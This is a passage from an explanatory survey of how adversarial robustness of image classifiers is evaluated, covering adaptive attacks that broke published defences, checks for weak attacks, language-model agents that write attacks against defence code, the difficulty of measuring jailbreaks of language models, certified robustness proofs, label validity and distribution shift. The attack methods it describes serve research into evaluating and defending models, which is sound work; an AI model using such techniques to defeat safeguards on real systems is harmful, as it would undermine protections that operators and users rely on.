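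Tramèr and colleagues first looked for gaps in the paper's testing. The designers had run their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps. Their only other attack was to transfer adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, and such transfers often fail even between networks of the same design. The designers had not tried attacks that query the defended network directly.

Next, Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find its adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's scores along a line through the image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even when the line covered a change of only 0.1%. The gradient reflected the flat stretch around the current point but not the next jump.

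This suggested an attack that measures the slope over a wider area. At each step, the attack estimated the average slope from 20,000 random changes about as large as the budget, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the version with adversarial training was 0.16%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from a claimed 13.1% to zero. It takes about 2 million evaluations of the network per image, but it uses no new technique. Adversarial training alone gives far more than 0.16%, so the added component had made the network worse.

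Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise to them, on the theory that their labels are less stable than those of ordinary images. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a change to the attacked image that made the network give it the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. When they averaged gradients over the noise, every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught none. The detector relied on traits of existing attacks, such as PGD's unusually confident errors, that an attacker who knows about them can avoid.

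Complicated defences can also contain simple faults. One classifier that used random sampling got an unaltered test image wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. Other defences had steps that did nothing except damage the gradient. One took the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result, which mathematically returns the original score but made the gradients numerically unstable. The defence failed once Tramèr and colleagues removed this step.

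### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that did not rely on adversarial training. It gives the network several copies of the image at different resolutions, all with random noise, and collects predictions from several layers instead of just the last. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the layers' scores and taking the third-highest for each class, so one badly fooled layer has little influence.

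In an unusual argument for the defence, its designers started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards a class such as "cat", and features of a cat appeared. This often happens with robust networks, so it suggested that the gradients were useful to an attacker. The defence also kept high accuracy under AutoAttack.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the published code and built up an attack piece by piece, with changes of up to 8/255:

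| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst result of this attack and a similar one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

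The attack's biggest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search for adversarial images, even though the final images still had to fool the full defence, so CrossMax was mostly making errors harder to find. Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the standard error is about 3 points on the lowest figure and 5 points on AutoAttack's, but a fall of 51 points is far too large to be chance. Gradients that look meaningful to people are therefore poor evidence of robustness, and so is high accuracy under AutoAttack when the defence is randomised.

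The re-evaluation also had to be corrected. In the first version of the attack, each stage measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous stage's result instead of from the original photograph, so the changes could add up. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reported changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and having a separate program check both the limit and the labels. An attack that breaks the rules of the test can push the measured accuracy below the true value, and the ordering at the start of this section then no longer holds.

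### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues suggest looking for results that would be impossible if an attack were working properly. The simplest check is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel. The attacker can then replace the whole photograph, so accuracy must fall to zero. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined failed a version of this check in its own paper. The designers' attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero on handwritten digits even when each pixel could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier can get more than about a tenth of identical images right when they come from ten equally common classes.

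Accuracy should also fall, or at least not rise, as the attack takes more steps. If a single step lowers accuracy more than many steps do, the longer search is probably getting stuck. If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, the evaluator has stopped it too early.

Query-only attacks should not find more errors than full-access ones, because an attacker with full access can ignore the gradients and just send queries. Yet Square Attack, which uses only queries, found far more errors in one digit classifier than PGD had, suggesting that the classifier's robust accuracy under PGD was too high. There was a similar warning about thermometer encoding before anyone broke it, when adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% that its designers reported under their direct attack. A gradient attack is also too weak if 100,000 random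 changes within the budget turn up an error that it missed.

A more direct check is to plant errors and see whether the attack finds them. Zhang and colleagues did this by retraining the defended network's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" found only 60% of the planted errors, so it would be unreasonable to trust it on the real defence.

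A score that passes these checks may still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published tests of the noise-based detector, but their attack defeated it completely. The warning signs were hard to see partly because the paper reported little besides detection rates.

### Automated evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. AutoAttack, which is a fixed set of attacks, missed most of the errors in "ensemble everything everywhere". But a language-model agent, which writes and runs code to complete a task, might read a defence's code and design an attack for it.

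Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 75 image defences in *AutoAdvExBench*. They took 24 from a course on evaluating robustness, where the code was written to be easy to analyse. The other 51 were research implementations, found by searching over 600,000 papers for defences with public code that still ran. The agent had to produce 1,000 altered images within the budget, and it succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy below half its clean accuracy.

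The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and beat 11 of the 51 defences. On the course exercises it beat 13 of 24. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 18 exercises, but the paper gives its result on the research code as 6 defences in one place and 9 in another. Both figures are below 11, so success on the tidy exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

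Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Carlini and colleagues split the attack into steps, and the Claude 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and completed the full attack on 11. No agent beat any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. These results are from early 2025, and coding agents have improved quickly since, so the 21% success rate is not necessarily a limit on what agents can do now. In 29 cases the agent never obtained the gradients that its attack needed, so a failed automated attack may not be evidence of how strong the defence is.

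*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a tool that screens for misleading gradients before running more than 50 attacks. According to the abstract, the screening detects gradient masking in 92% of cases. But Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 cases, so the figure doesn't show how well the screening would work on new defences. The main signal is also questionable, because it flags networks with a large average gradient. Rounding and thermometer encoding make gradients vanish, so a defence that uses either would score close to zero. Among ten leaderboard networks, gradients tended to be larger where robust accuracy was lower, and the two flagged networks were the two least robust, so the signal may just be picking out weaker networks.

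*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare models' robustness without attacking them. The method calculates one gradient for each of a few ordinary images and measures how well the areas where the gradient is large match the outlines in the image. Without using any robustness scores, it ordered pairs of models the same way as standard attacks 83.72% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten images are enough, so the method takes little computation, and the paper presents it as a first filter, not a guarantee. It could overrate a defence like "ensemble everything everywhere", which has meaningful-looking gradients but little robustness.

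### Why language models are harder to evaluate

The failures so far all concern the simple question of whether a small change to an image alters its label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluation is harder still for language models that write free text. One example is testing for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its developers tried to prevent. An image classifier's errors are easy to count, but an evaluator counting jailbreaks must first decide whether each output is harmful. Evaluators often leave that decision to another language model, which may count any answer other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak and which attackers may also fool.

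Prompts also have no limit equivalent to the 8/255 budget for images. A model should not give harmful help whatever the prompt, so the attacker can write anything. Searching this space is hard because text changes in whole words or characters, which makes gradients much less useful, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures than automated attacks do. Researchers therefore lack the kind of strong, repeatable automated search that exposed flaws in so many image defences. Companies may also change a model without announcing it, and then nobody can check an earlier result.

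The argument applies less strongly to text classifiers with a fixed set of classes. People can still count these classifiers' errors once they agree on the correct label, as they do with hand-written examples for natural language inference. Searching over text and bounding the attack are still problems.

### Proof by adding noise

A proof of robustness doesn't require a search for adversarial examples. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues established as a way to certify networks in 2019, can turn any classifier *f* into a new classifier that has such a proof. To classify an image *x*, the new classifier adds random noise η to every value in each of many copies of *x* and returns the label that *f* gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

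Suppose *f* labels a noisy copy of an image *x* "cat" with probability *p*, and an attacker then changes the image by δ. The noisy copies are now spread around *x* + δ. To prove that the prediction is robust, we need the lowest probability of "cat" that any network with the same *p* could give for these new copies.

Think of *f* as marking out a region of image space where it answers "cat". All we know is that the noise around *x* lands in this region with probability *p*. The worst region for the defender contains points that were likely before the move and are unlikely after it. For a possible noisy image *z*, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

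$$\frac{\text{density around }x}{\text{density around }x+\delta}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2-2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio depends on *z* only through how far *z* lies from *x* in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (That taking the points with the highest ratio is optimal is a standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma.)

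Along any one direction, the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. Let Φ be the normal distribution function, so that Φ(1.28) is about 0.9. For the region to have probability *p*, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*. The attacker's move brings the centre of the noise closer to this boundary by the length of δ, so

$$P\big(f(x+\delta+\eta)=\text{cat}\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

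"Cat" is certain to remain the most common label as long as this probability is above one half, which is true for every change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64 in L2 distance. No attack within that distance can change the answer, including attacks not yet invented.

The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of half the range from black to white, so developers train the network on noisy images. Less noise makes the images easier to classify but shrinks the radius for any given *p*.

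Nobody knows *p* exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. Suppose 900 of 1,000 noisy copies come out as "cat". At a confidence level of 99.9%, a common choice, the lower bound on *p* is about 0.867, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.56. With 90,000 out of 100,000, the radius is 0.63. Even if every copy comes out as "cat", certifying a large radius takes a large sample. At σ = 0.5, the evaluator can then certify a radius of at most 1.23 with 1,000 copies and about 1.91 with 100,000.

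Certifying the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set takes 10 million runs of the network at 1,000 copies per image, and a billion at 100,000 copies. At a confidence level of 99.9%, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so on average up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false.

### Proof by bounding the network

Other methods give proofs without a probability of error. Bound propagation starts with the range that each pixel value can take within the budget and calculates the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron calculates 2*a* − 3*b*, where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, no change within the budget can alter the label.

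The ranges are usually too wide because the calculation assumes that *a* and *b* can take their worst values together, although both depend on the same pixels and may never do so. The excess grows from layer to layer. More careful methods track how the neurons depend on the input, but they need more computation. Talluri's tool uses one of the best known, alpha-CROWN, only for networks with fewer than a million parameters. The programs can also be wrong, and Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

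A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change. If *Z* is the list of class scores, there is a number *L* such that

$$\|Z(x+\delta)-Z(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Suppose a network's vector of class scores changes by at most *L* times the length of any change δ to the input. The gap between any two scores then changes by at most √2 × *L* times the length of δ. If the correct class leads by *m*, no change shorter than *m*/(√2 *L*) can alter the label. With *L* = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a certified radius of 0.141, or 36/255. The check takes a single run of the network, but limiting *L* restricts what the network can learn.

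Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, compare networks of this kind at an L2 budget of 36/255 and add their own, LipShiFT, which adapts a vision transformer. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 82.1% / 70.0% | 55.5% / 41.5% | 46.7% / 33.6% |
| CHORD LiResNet (2024) | 87.0% / 78.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% |
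| LipShiFT (2025) | 73.6% / 65.2% | 44.5% / 35.8% | 36.2% / 28.1% |

LipShiFT's certified accuracy is far above the 33.1% of an earlier transformer on CIFAR-10, but well below that of the best network. Its figures also need some caution because Menon and colleagues reduce their estimate of *L* by a factor meant to compensate for dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random. They call this compensation empirical. A certificate calculated from *L* is a proof only if the reduced value is still a true upper limit.

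For CHORD LiResNet on CIFAR-10, true robust accuracy at this budget must lie between 78.1% and 87.0%. An attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof could raise the lower one. But the budget is small, and proofs still cover a much smaller range of perturbations than attacks suggest is safe. The best network on the L2 leaderboard withstands known attacks on 84.97% of images at a budget of 0.5, about three and a half times the budget used for CHORD LiResNet.

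### Changes and errors outside a certificate

A certificate applies to one measure of distance, and the guarantee can be very small when converted to another. The L2 smoothing radius of 0.64 covers a shift of only about 3 colour levels in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. An L2 budget of 36/255 covers a shift of 0.65 of a level, less than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Covering every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the same label to at least 99.975% of noisy copies.

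The proof covers only inputs within the certified radius. The nearest error may be just outside it or much further away, because the radius depends on the method of proof as well as the classifier. An attack is still the only practical way to find out which.

A certificate guarantees only that nearby images get the same label, so a certified label can still be wrong. CHORD LiResNet mislabels 13% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and some of those errors may well be certifiable. Certified accuracy excludes them because the test set comes with correct labels, which nobody has when the classifier is in use. An attacker who makes a change larger than the certified radius can also produce an image that the classifier labels wrongly and certifies.

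## Whether the altered input still deserves its label

A robust-accuracy test compares the classifier's output on an altered image with the label of the original image. Nobody relabels the altered images. Evaluators assume that a change within the budget is too small to affect the true label, meaning the label that people would give. Where that assumption fails, the test can miscount in either direction:

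| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | Correct, and counted as correct | Wrong, and counted as wrong |
| True label changes | Wrong, but counted as correct | Possibly correct, but counted as wrong |

Some altered images also stop showing any class clearly, and then no output is right.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stuck just above 70% when clean accuracy was close to 100%. They first tested whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's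 test loss from its size and the amount of training data:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked test images. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only *E*. For generated images as good as real ones, the fit gave *E* = 0.48, *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

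A straight line fitted to the trained networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × *L*, converts the loss into accuracy under attack. At a loss of 0.48, the predicted ceiling is 89.8%. Worse training images lower the ceiling. With images from one of the best generators in the study, *E* rises to 0.56 and the ceiling falls to about 84%.

The law worked well within the range of the experiments. It implied that the previous record network was too large for its amount of training data, and a 79-million-parameter network then beat that 267-million-parameter network by about a point using the same amount of computation.

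The ceiling is much less certain, since flattening curves suggest that one exists but don't establish where it is. The best network in the study reached 73.71%, so the estimate depends on both the law and the straight line holding for another 16 points beyond the data. A second formula, which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to images of every quality, gave *E* = 0.52, or about 87% on the same line. All the networks also had the same basic design and training method. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found a similar flattening in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where each doubling of the data helped less, although its estimates for randomized smoothing scaled well with data.

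Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. Their record network took just over 10²¹. The estimate is very sensitive to the target accuracy, because the law implies that halving the remaining distance to the ceiling takes about 370 times as much computation, even when it is split between *N* and *D* in the best proportion. An accuracy of 85% would need only 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations, while the human accuracy in the study, 90.46%, is slightly above the 89.8% ceiling given by the rounded constants. The estimate shows that scaling up this method is impractical, but its exponent could easily be wrong by several units.

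### People look at the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their original class. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

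On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they had also correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels is based on this estimate.

The study classified only 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, as invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

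The attack explains only about 6 of the 9.5 points of human error. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, so they got some of the unaltered ones wrong too. That is unsurprising, since the network's clean accuracy of 93.68% implies that it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack.

The study also used only three labellers, all from the research team. Nobody labelled the other 7,371 attacked images, some of which may also be invalid. All the images came from attacks on a single network. The close match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling is therefore weak evidence that invalid images cause the ceiling, because either figure could be off by several points.

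Later evidence is mixed. Fort argues that attacks within 8/255 on a strong version of his "ensemble everything everywhere" defence often change what people see as well. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house the network classified as a road and a sea it classified as a mountain, and most of the audience chose the same labels as the network. But he designed the defence, chose the two images, and gave the audience only a few classes to pick from.

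*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested six people on an attack that lays geometric patterns over photographs. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, so most of the altered images still deserved their labels. The test used only 25 images per level, from ten easily distinguished classes.

Evaluators can check labels as part of the test. For common changes to images, *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of models that make choices about text and images, counted an attack as successful only if the altered image passed a label check. This lowered the measured success rate on every dataset and for every model.

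Wrong labels can distort robustness results even when nobody has altered the images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, and compared the accuracy of 22 image-and-text models with what their ordinary ImageNet scores would predict. On average, the models scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with the corrected ones.

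### Whether the same changes fool people

Psychologists and computer scientists have also tested whether adversarial changes affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used models matched to the first stage of human vision to make adversarial examples that transferred well between networks. These images influenced the labels people chose when they had little time to look. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the effect generally disappeared when people had enough time. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues also report that subtle changes affect people. But a change can influence some people's choices without altering the label most people would give, so neither result by itself shows that a test's labels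 are wrong.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a stronger effect with images made by attacking robust networks. As Bartoldson and colleagues describe the work, small L2 changes to detailed ImageNet photographs misled people, more easily if the attacked network had first been made robust. Extra time did not always help people identify the right class.

A likely reason is that a robust network does not rely on faint patterns, so an attacker can fool it only by changing features that people also use. If so, invalid labels matter most when testing the most robust networks. An ordinary network fails on thousands of attacked images that people still recognise, while a very robust network makes fewer errors, and a larger share of them may be on images that no longer deserve their label.

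*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports other experiments that found much weaker agreement between people and networks on adversarial images. Agreement varied widely between participants and between images, and it dropped almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. People often seemed to guess from superficial features such as colour, which is a particular concern for Fort's demonstration because its list of classes is short.

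*Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often work out what label a machine gave to an adversarial image, including handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed. Working out the machine's label is different from judging what the image shows, since someone may see why a network mistook a daisy for a jaguar and still call it a daisy.

### When the label changes and the output does not

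A classifier can also give the same output after a change that should alter it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found this weakness across several tasks and network designs. They attribute it partly to the usual cross-entropy loss, which doesn't train a network to use every feature that matters to the task. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that networks trained to resist small changes had this weakness to a greater degree than ordinary ones.

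In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether alterations within the budget changed the label people gave to handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Their program searched for the training image of another class most similar to the digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards that image within the budget. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

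With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, the program changed the label people gave to 37% of 100 digits, and hand editing did so for 88% of 50. One network had been proven at least 87% accurate under any change of that size. On the program's 100 digits, the network's output matched the original labels 96% of the time, but it matched the labels people gave the altered digits 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed accuracy only against the original labels.

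These digits were altered to change their class, so the 12% does not estimate the network's accuracy on altered digits in general. The comparison with an ordinary network is fairer. At a budget of 0.3, on the digits that people relabeled, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that budget never did.

Changing the budget can't remove the problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of what an image shows. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by an L2 distance of 19, and so does random noise that people hardly notice. A network whose label stays the same under every change of that size will mislabel the pineapple, while the noise may still change the label given by a network with a smaller budget. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer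 together than images of different classes would solve the problem, but anyone who had one could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labeled image.

The budget of 0.4 for digits is extreme, since 0.5 can erase a digit altogether. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain and that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. The usual budget is much smaller, at 8/255, but even there Bartoldson and colleagues' count implies that about 280 of the 10,000 attacked images looked like another class to most of the people who labelled them. To score 100% on that test, a network would have to give those images their original labels.

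### Whether robust networks see as people do

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures, with ten people judging each one.

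Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, while the other participants' majority choice matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' figures are low partly because of the test's design. The two classifiers compared on each image always gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them, and the average over all four classifiers had to be 50%. No classifier did much better than the rest, although the design allowed for it.

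Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the images, provide better evidence. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A classifier's agreement with participants was not significantly related to its robust accuracy. The images were unusual because they had been selected to make robust networks disagree. They were also not small changes to photographs, so adversarial training had not directly taught the classifiers how to label them.

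Reznik and colleagues had no ordinary networks for comparison, so they can't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement. An earlier experiment they describe suggests that it does. Golan and colleagues (2020) made images that an ordinary network and a robust one classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust one.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a link across 144 networks and 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network with recordings from the visual cortex, some with people's behaviour, and some measure accuracy on distorted or unusual images. The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy that each group's average score explained:

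| Type of benchmark | Budget of 0.25/255 | Budget of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on image tasks | 19.4% | 2.3% |

None of the links at 1/255 was statistically significant, and even that budget is only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better, especially those measuring human-like processing of texture or a preference for shape over texture. But 105 benchmarks at three budgets give 315 correlations, and about 16 of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Adversarial training could also produce both the robustness and the preference for shape, so making a network more human-like in these respects might not make it more robust.

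Hoak and colleagues also left out seven networks whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. They suspect that altered or masked gradients were the cause, and that earlier reports overstated these networks' robustness.

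## How adversarial tests differ from distribution-shift tests

Classifiers also lose accuracy without any attack when the inputs they receive in use come from a different population than the inputs developers used to train and test them. This difference is called a distribution shift. To measure its effect, evaluators count the classifier's errors on inputs from a new population. People often call the resulting accuracy "robustness", the same word they use for accuracy under attack, but the two figures average over different inputs.

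### Kinds of shift

The simplest distribution-shift test uses a new sample of the same classes. Someone repeats the original collection procedure, with the same class names and similar sources, but can't reproduce every choice the first collectors made, so the new photographs differ slightly in framing, difficulty or style.

Corruptions damage existing inputs in ways that cameras, weather and file formats can, such as with noise, blur, fog, low contrast or compression. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published a standard benchmark in 2019 with 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. A program applies them to every test image without using the classifier.

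Other shifts come from differences in camera, hospital, country, time period or user. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) mentions a collection of datasets with such shifts. A classifier trained on scans from one hospital may be used at another with both different patients and a different scanner.

Class frequencies can also change while the inputs within each class stay the same. Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies 99% of legitimate emails and 90% of spam. Its accuracy is 94.5% if half of emails are spam and 98.1% if a tenth are, although it classifies each email the same way in both cases.

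### Two averages

Let *P* be the old population and *Q* the new one. The error under a shift and the error under attack are then

$$\text{shift error}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\ne y\big]\qquad\qquad \text{adversarial error}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]\Big].$$

Shift error is an ordinary error rate on new inputs. Adversarial error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy, is the error rate on the original inputs after replacing each one with its worst permitted version.

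*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial error and shift error in terms of the error set, the region of image space where the classifier is wrong. Shift error is the share of the shifted distribution *Q* that falls inside this set. Adversarial error is the share of the original distribution *P* that lies within ε of it. A thin error set can pass within ε of nearly every image in *P* but contain almost none of the images in *Q*, in which case adversarial error is near 100% and shift error is near zero.

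| | Distribution-shift test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inputs | A collector, or a program that applies a fixed corruption | An attacker or an attack program |
| Whether the choice depends on the classifier | No, every classifier gets the same inputs | Usually yes, each classifier gets inputs chosen against it |
| What the score estimates | Accuracy on one particular new population | The share of old inputs with no error within the budget, estimated from above |
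| What a good score shows | Similar accuracy on further inputs from that population | The attacks tried found few errors, though others may exist |
| What a bad score shows | Errors at about that rate on that population | Errors close to ordinary inputs, at an unknown rate when nobody searches for them |

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) defines adversarial attacks so that they can depend on the classifier. The attacker sees both the trained classifier and the test input before choosing how to change the input, whereas under a distribution shift the test input comes from another distribution. Some tests mix the two. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of unaltered photographs chosen because one network misclassified them.

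Testing on more images gives a more precise estimate of a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift. It improves an estimate of adversarial accuracy less, because it doesn't reveal the errors that the attack missed.

Labels can be wrong in either kind of test. When evaluators collect new photographs, people label them. Corruption tests, like adversarial tests, reuse the original images' labels, so a label may no longer be correct after very thick fog is added to an image.

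### An attack as a distribution shift

The two kinds of error have an exact mathematical connection. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) compares an adversary who moves individual inputs with one who replaces the whole population. The second adversary must choose a new population whose inputs can be paired with the old ones, with no pair more than ε apart and no input left over. The smallest ε for which such a pairing exists is the infinity-Wasserstein distance, *W*∞, between the two populations.

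If the rule applies within each class and the class frequencies stay fixed, the two adversaries can do equal damage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]\Big]\;=\;\sup_{Q:\;W_\infty(P_y,\,Q_y)\le\epsilon\text{ for every class }y}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\ne y\big].$$

Here *P*ᵧ and *Q*ᵧ are the inputs of class *y* in each population, and "sup" means the largest value the error can reach or approach.

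For example, suppose the whole population is 1,000 equally likely photographs, and 400 of them have a misclassified image within ε. Replacing each of the 400 with that image and leaving the other 600 alone gives a new population with an error rate of 40%, and no photograph has moved further than ε. No other permitted population can have a higher error rate, because none of the 600 has a misclassified image within ε.

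For some extremely irregular error sets, the probability that an input lies within ε of an error may not be well defined. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, state precise conditions under which it is. For inputs that are lists of numbers, it is enough that the loss is a Lebesgue measurable function of the input, which roughly means that the regions where the classifier is right and wrong have well-defined volumes. Practical classifiers meet this condition.

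The limit ε applies to each input separately, not to the average distance that inputs move. Under an average limit, an adversary could leave 90% of inputs unchanged and move the other 10% by 10ε each. Pydi and Jog show that the largest error under an average limit is at least as high as the adversarial error, so robust accuracy does not guarantee accuracy under that wider set of shifts.

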